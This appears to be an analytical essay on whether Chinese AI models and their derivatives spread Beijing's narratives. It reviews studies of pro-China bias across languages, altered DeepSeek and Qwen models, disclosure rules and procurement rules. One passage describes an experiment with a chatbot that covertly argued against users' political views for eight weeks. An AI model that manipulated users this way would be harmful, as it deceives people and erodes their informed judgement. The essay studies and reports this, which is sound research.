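Chatbots that search the web can also pick up a slant while answering. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots, ten of them Western, on ten pro-China false claims. The chatbots repeated the claims 24 percent of the time in English and 33 percent in Mandarin. France's Mistral debunked a story about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president in English but confirmed it in Mandarin, citing the state news agency Xinhua. DeepSeek's rate rose from 30 to 50 percent, a difference of only four answers out of twenty.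 ChatGPT and two others repeated the claims more often in English.

### Telling the two causes apart

If training data were the only cause, Chinese and American models trained on similar data would lean toward Beijing to a similar degree, mostly in Chinese and languages with related scripts. If a company's later training were the cause, its models would differ from American ones in the same language and would be most guided in the languages that the later training covered. The regulator's tests give companies most reason to cover Chinese, so either cause could make a Chinese model more guided in Chinese than in English. Separating the two causes requires a comparison with an American model.

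*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) made this comparison with 36,000 prompts for each model. The researchers asked two Chinese and two American models to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 political issues, half concerning China and half the United States. They checked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash against 500 human-labelled examples, then used it to classify the stance of each text. Each cell in the table gives the rate in English, then in Chinese.

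| Model | Only favourable, China issues | Only favourable, US issues | Refusals, China issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% → 30.2% | 6.1% → 11.1% | 0.5% → 3.7% |
| Qwen-3 | 6.3% → 29.5% | 4.1% → 9.2% | 1.7% → 5.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% → 22.1% | 10.2% → 18.5% | 1.4% → 0.9% |
| Llama-3.3 | 7.0% → 16.7% | 10.7% → 15.8% | 1.5% → 1.6% |

All four models wrote more favourably about China in Chinese, as expected if models pick up propaganda from the Chinese text they read. Purely favourable texts about the United States also became more common in Chinese, so part of the increase may reflect a general tendency to write more one-sidedly in that language. Subtracting the rise on US issues from the rise on China issues leaves about 14 percentage points for DeepSeek and 18 for Qwen, compared with 8 for GPT-4o-mini and 5 for Llama. On US issues, the share of mostly or wholly critical texts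 also rose from about 19 to 30 percent for both Chinese models, but fell slightly for the American ones. The Chinese companies' training may account for these differences, but their models may also have read more Chinese text. Refusals are clearer evidence of the companies' training, because they rose noticeably only in the Chinese models and reading propaganda is unlikely to make a model refuse.

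Lim and Röttger found that language affected a text's stance slightly more than the model's country of origin did, but Pan and Xu found that origin affected refusals much more than language did. Both results can hold if stance depends heavily on the text a model was trained on and refusals depend mainly on how its maker trained it to respond.

*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found signs of both causes. The study turned 1,200 news stories into general questions without names or places, then put them to R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English. GPT-4o labelled 6.83 percent of R1's answers in simplified Chinese as propaganda, 2.42 percent in traditional Chinese and 0.08 percent in English. The figures for o3-mini-high were 4.83, 1.58 and 0.17 percent. The similar decline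 in both models suggests that training data is a cause, especially as the two scripts represent the same language but come from different media environments.

GPT-4o found anti-American framing in 5 percent of R1's answers in simplified Chinese and in none of o3-mini-high's answers in any language. Either DeepSeek's training or OpenAI's could explain the difference, and GPT-4o, which did the scoring, is also an OpenAI model.

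Qwen3's defence of the government's record in Xinjiang is hard to explain by its training text alone. Chinese state media publish a lot in English, but so do the government's critics. If Alibaba had trained the model on sensitive questions in Chinese and English but not in Thai or Hindi, that would produce the pattern Colville and colleagues saw. CAISI's results for Kimi show a similar pattern, with some guidance in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic.

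Lim and Röttger's much larger test somewhat supports the idea that Qwen is gentler on China in English than American models. About 27 percent of its English texts on China issues were mostly or wholly critical, compared with 33 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 40 percent for Llama-3.3, although its share of purely favourable texts was close to theirs. Lim and Röttger didn't test Thai or Hindi. To check the Xinjiang result, researchers would need to ask Qwen3 and an American model the same questions many times in all three languages.

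## Do open-weight models carry the Party's narratives abroad?

For an official Chinese narrative to reach a reader abroad through an open-weight model, a Chinese company has to release the weights, a developer elsewhere has to build a product on them, and someone has to ask that product about China. The reader may never learn which model produced the answer, because the developer can rename the model. Colville and colleagues have examples of all this happening, but the number of people affected is much harder to estimate.

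### How many developers use Chinese models

In the first half of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 39 percent of all fine-tuned models on Hugging Face. Colville and colleagues take this figure from the ATOM Project, an American non-profit. Qwen's total downloads on Hugging Face overtook those of Meta's Llama around September. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had more than 9.5 million downloads in October and November 2025, and developers built over 2,800 other models on it.

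Chinese models' share of global AI workloads also rose from about 1 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent by the end of 2025, according to an estimate cited by the House Homeland Security Committee in *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The investigation looked at Airbnb, among other companies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, including a customer-support assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day.

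Other figures seem to conflict with these. ChinaFile cites Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, who said that 80 percent of the start-ups approaching his firm use a Chinese open model. He probably meant 80 percent of those that use open models. ChinaFile also cites Ramp, a financial services firm, which estimates that only 0.1 percent of American businesses subscribe to DeepSeek. But Ramp's figure would miss companies that download a model for free. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer, according to the House investigation.

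None of these figures measures how often people ask the resulting products about China. A download may be a student's experiment, and much of any workload may be computer code.

### Altered versions of DeepSeek

In June 2025 Colville reported that an "uncensored" copy of R1 still said Taiwan had been part of China "since ancient times". He didn't identify the copy, which was probably one of the smaller models the project could run on its own computers. DeepSeek made its small models by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's output, so the slogan could have come from Qwen. Naseh and colleagues found very little censorship in the small models when they asked in English, which suggests such answers are unusual.

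The same China Media Project article covers several products from companies outside China:

| Product | What the developer did | What the project found |
|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-32B (Bespoke Labs, US) | Trained a new model using R1 | More balanced than R1, but repeated the "ancient times" claim about Taiwan |
| R1-1776 (Perplexity, US) | Retrained R1 on subjects that China censors | Gave the official line on Taiwanese identity when asked in Chinese |
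| DeepSeek on Nvidia's NIM service (US) | Left it unaltered | Called Taiwan's return to China an "unstoppable historical trend" |
| A "sovereign" Indian chatbot | Left it unaltered | Repeated official positions on Xinjiang, Taiwan and the disputed Himalayan border |
| A chatbot from Ola (India) | Apparently adapted R1 | Answered questions about China that R1 refuses, but refused criticism of India's government |

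The two unaltered copies show that companies sometimes pass on a model without changing its politics, but they can't show whether retraining works. Bespoke-Stratos and R1-1776 are better tests of that, and some guidance remained in both. Colville and colleagues say that Bespoke Labs built its models from both Qwen and DeepSeek, so the guidance in them could have come from either. Ola's chatbot suggests that developers can change which subjects a model avoids when they have a reason to.

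### Abeja and NurAI

Abeja, a listed Japanese company backed by Google and Nvidia, has received 100 million yen from Japan's economy ministry to develop new AI models. Colville and colleagues tested ABEJA-Qwen2.5-7b-Japanese-v0.1, which Abeja built on Qwen2.5. When they asked the model in Japanese about human rights violations in Xinjiang, it briefly listed the allegations and added the Chinese government's denials. In one answer it described itself as a product of Alibaba Cloud and wrote, "I am inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government."

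That answer is good evidence of inheritance, because Abeja had no reason to teach its model that Alibaba had made it. However, the researchers needed several attempts to get an answer in Chinese, and they don't say how often the model identified itself with Alibaba. Abeja's model gave hard propaganda on religious freedom and China's reputation, although Qwen2.5 is relatively mild. It acknowledged that Japan holds the disputed Senkaku islands when the question used only their Japanese name, but said they had been Chinese territory since ancient times when the researchers added the Chinese name, Diaoyu.

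In Malaysia, the Chinese state played a more direct part. Zetrix AI, which runs online government services there, built a chatbot called NurAI on DeepSeek's V3 model, with DeepSeek's technical help. It markets NurAI to Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia as the first chatbot to follow Islamic law. Zetrix also runs a joint AI centre with a company owned by the government of Guangxi, a province in southern China.

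NurAI's answers varied with small changes in wording. When Colville and colleagues asked in English about "the history of Taiwan as its own country", they got a balanced answer. When they wrote "it's own country", NurAI called Taiwan an inalienable part of China. They think the stray apostrophe made the model revert to its base training. But they don't report how many times they tried each spelling, and DeepSeek can give different answers to the same prompt.

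Answers also differed by language, but no single language was freest. Some questions produced hard propaganda in English but more balanced answers, with Western news sources, in Malay and Indonesian. On China's international reputation, however, the Malay and Indonesian answers were entirely positive. On its human rights reputation, they listed accusations but added a Foreign Ministry claim that 120 countries supported China's policy. The only visible sources for these answers were two Indonesian news outlets that have cooperation agreements with Chinese state media.

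Some answers in Malay combined Chinese policy with religion. NurAI's output presented support for Taiwan's democracy as contrary to an "Islamic perspective" that recognises the One China principle. When asked whether Xi Jinping is a dictator, NurAI responded with a warning against labelling people hastily. Zetrix's adaptation probably contributed to the religious reasoning, since V3 is unlikely to have supplied it alone. Because NurAI is closed, the researchers could test only the finished product and couldn't separate DeepSeek's influence from that of Zetrix's training and sources.

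### Kimi's hosted and downloadable versions

Colville and colleagues found that the downloadable version of Kimi-K2-Thinking was more censored than the one on Moonshot's international website, contrary to the common assumption that downloading a Chinese model makes it less censored. The version on Hugging Face, which had no internet access, kept close to the official line on Xinjiang, religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. The website gave balanced answers to some of the same questions, citing sources such as Human Rights Watch. On others it began to answer, then stopped and displayed a refusal.

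The researchers attribute the difference mainly to web search. That is plausible, but Moonshot had also given the hosted version extra training, which could explain part of it. The result still matters for developers abroad, because they would build on the downloadable version. A developer who connects it to good sources may get better answers. CAISI's results suggest that the problem is more limited in English than in Chinese.

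Web search can also introduce a slant. When the researchers asked the hosted version for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, it consistently put a study tour of southern Xinjiang first. One of the two universities behind the tour has worked with the Xinjiang authorities on publicity, but the researchers couldn't connect the tour itself to the government. The recommendation might simply reflect what the search found.

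### Can developers retrain the guidance away?

Colville and colleagues found that no retraining removed the guidance completely, but complete removal is a demanding standard, and applying it obscures how much the retraining achieved. The China Media Project itself found Bespoke-Stratos more balanced than R1. Naseh and colleagues' results for DeepSeek's small models also show that a model can learn from R1 without taking on most of its censorship. Those tests were in English and would have missed much soft propaganda, so they don't settle the matter either.

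Colville and colleagues also cite research in which a "de-censored" model became censored again after it was compressed to run on weaker hardware. This matters in practice because many people use compressed models, but it also implies that the retraining had worked on the full-sized version. The examples above come from only a few answers each. Researchers could measure what remains after retraining by putting the same questions to a base model and its derivative many times in several languages.

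### Do people ask these products about China?

Carl Franzen, executive editor of the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that businesses mostly use AI for questions such as "Where is my order?" Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies in the House investigation used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, which supports Franzen's point. Cursor, a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, according to a CNBC report reposted by Slashdot.

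Yaqiu Wang, a fellow at the University of Chicago, replies that political censorship also shapes a model's training data, so misinformation can spread into unrelated subjects. ChinaFile quotes no measurements to support this, and CEIAS found little official messaging in DeepSeek's answers about food and geography. A more convincing reply is that some products, including NurAI, invite general questions about politics and religion. The risk depends on how many people use such chatbots, but the adoption figures don't count them separately.

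### Is there a state plan?

Low prices and good performance could explain most of this adoption. In a 2025 survey of 292 European AI users by the research firm Artificial Analysis, 87 percent said they would be willing to use Chinese models. A product director at Zhipu AI (Z.ai) has described openness as a way to expand the market for the company's paid services.

Colville and colleagues nevertheless call open release "a deliberate choice by the Chinese government". They cite the 2021 five-year plan, which encouraged developers to share their code, but say its purpose was faster technological progress. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also stresses industry. It says in *Two Loops* that open models help China spread AI through its factories, which then produce data for better models.

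There is better evidence that Beijing also wants influence through AI. The State Council has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and an article in a Propaganda Department journal proposed using AI to offer foreign audiences an alternative to Western narratives. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi called for both openness and control in a speech that July, and argues that the government has yet to decide how to balance them. By October it had proposed export controls on AI. The proposal made foreign users worry about losing access, according to The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026).

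However, if domestic rules shape a model and foreign developers choose it for its price, it can carry official positions abroad whether or not anyone in Beijing intended that.

### How different are American models?

Defenders of Chinese AI often say that American companies restrict their models too. Wang calls this a "false equivalence". She argues that American restrictions mostly concern safety and are open to public debate, at least in principle, while the Chinese state imposes its restrictions and allows no appeal.

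That is an important difference in accountability, but it doesn't make American models neutral. They also lean toward Beijing when they answer in Chinese, because of their training data. Colville and colleagues themselves cite a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, in which about a fifth of answers on Ukraine from four popular chatbots drew on Russian state-attributed sources. An open-weight model also has an advantage over a closed American one, because outside developers can examine and retrain it. The concern about Chinese models is that few developers do so with politics in mind.

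### Do slanted answers change people's minds?

A person who reads a slanted answer may not believe it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

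Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a two-option question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstated the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

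The covert condition resembles ordinary use of a product built on a Chinese model. Participants used the chatbot for their own purposes, didn't know about the slant, and encountered it only when the subject came up. The experimental chatbot was also set up to change people's minds, which Qwen and DeepSeek generally aren't, so the effect of those models on opinion could be even smaller.

The result may not apply to China, for two reasons. First, the participants already had a view on the policy, while many people have no settled view on Xinjiang or the South China Sea and may be easier to influence. Second, the experiment measured opinions, but soft propaganda often works by leaving out facts. Someone who asks how many children died in the Wenchuan earthquake and gets no number may keep the same opinion of the Chinese government and still be less informed.

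Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, gives a reason to expect more influence. An AI wrote all the replies in his experiments, but participants argued back less and changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI. The disagreements were direct, though, on questions such as the best time of day to exercise, so they are closer to the open conversation than to the covert one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reviews similar experiments and finds no evidence so far of comparable effects outside experiments.

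### Disclosure in the European Union

Colville and colleagues want the EU to make companies prominently disclose the base model behind an AI product. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but not to say which one. It also puts heavier duties on "providers", who develop models, than on "deployers", who use someone else's model.

This creates a gap, because a developer outside the EU could adapt DeepSeek, rename it and post it on Hugging Face. A European company could then offer it to the public without mentioning DeepSeek. If the company substantially retrained the model, it would count as a provider and face more paperwork, so it has a reason to leave any guidance in place. Sarah Cook, an independent researcher writing for the think tank CEPA, also supports disclosure.

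The proposal may do less for ordinary users than its supporters hope. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested two kinds of notice on 60 British policy issues. Telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue, but a label made little difference. "Built on Qwen" is closer to a label, and it wouldn't show whether the developer had removed the guidance. The disclosure would be more useful to journalists, researchers and business customers, who would know which products to test.

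Colville and colleagues also say that disclosure would cost developers nothing extra. That seems optimistic when a model has passed between several developers and been renamed, since someone has to trace its origin. Their proposal to use the EU's free computing facilities to find out which retraining methods work would address the main gap in the evidence.

### Procurement limits in the United States

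In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published the report of their investigation. The two Republican chairmen warn that anyone can adapt and rename a Chinese model, and that each new product carries "the original model's training and behavior". Their concerns are mostly about security and economic dependence.

Smalley reports that the chairmen make 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" listing what an AI product contains. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

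Many American companies had already objected to broader restrictions. Constantin's *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (2026) reports that nearly 200 start-ups told the Trump administration in July that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would put hundreds of start-ups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta then warned that premature regulation would stifle competition, according to *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. These companies have money at stake. The chairmen's proposal is narrower than the ban the start-ups feared, but a company with federal contracts might still have to stop using Chinese models or keep a separate system for its federal work.

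The procurement limits are poorly targeted as a defence against Party narratives. They wouldn't affect NurAI, Abeja, or an American company's chatbot that has no connection with federal work. They would also treat all Chinese models alike, regardless of how much guidance each contains. Testers could use systematic evaluation to distinguish the models, but only if they ask political questions in several languages and publish the results.
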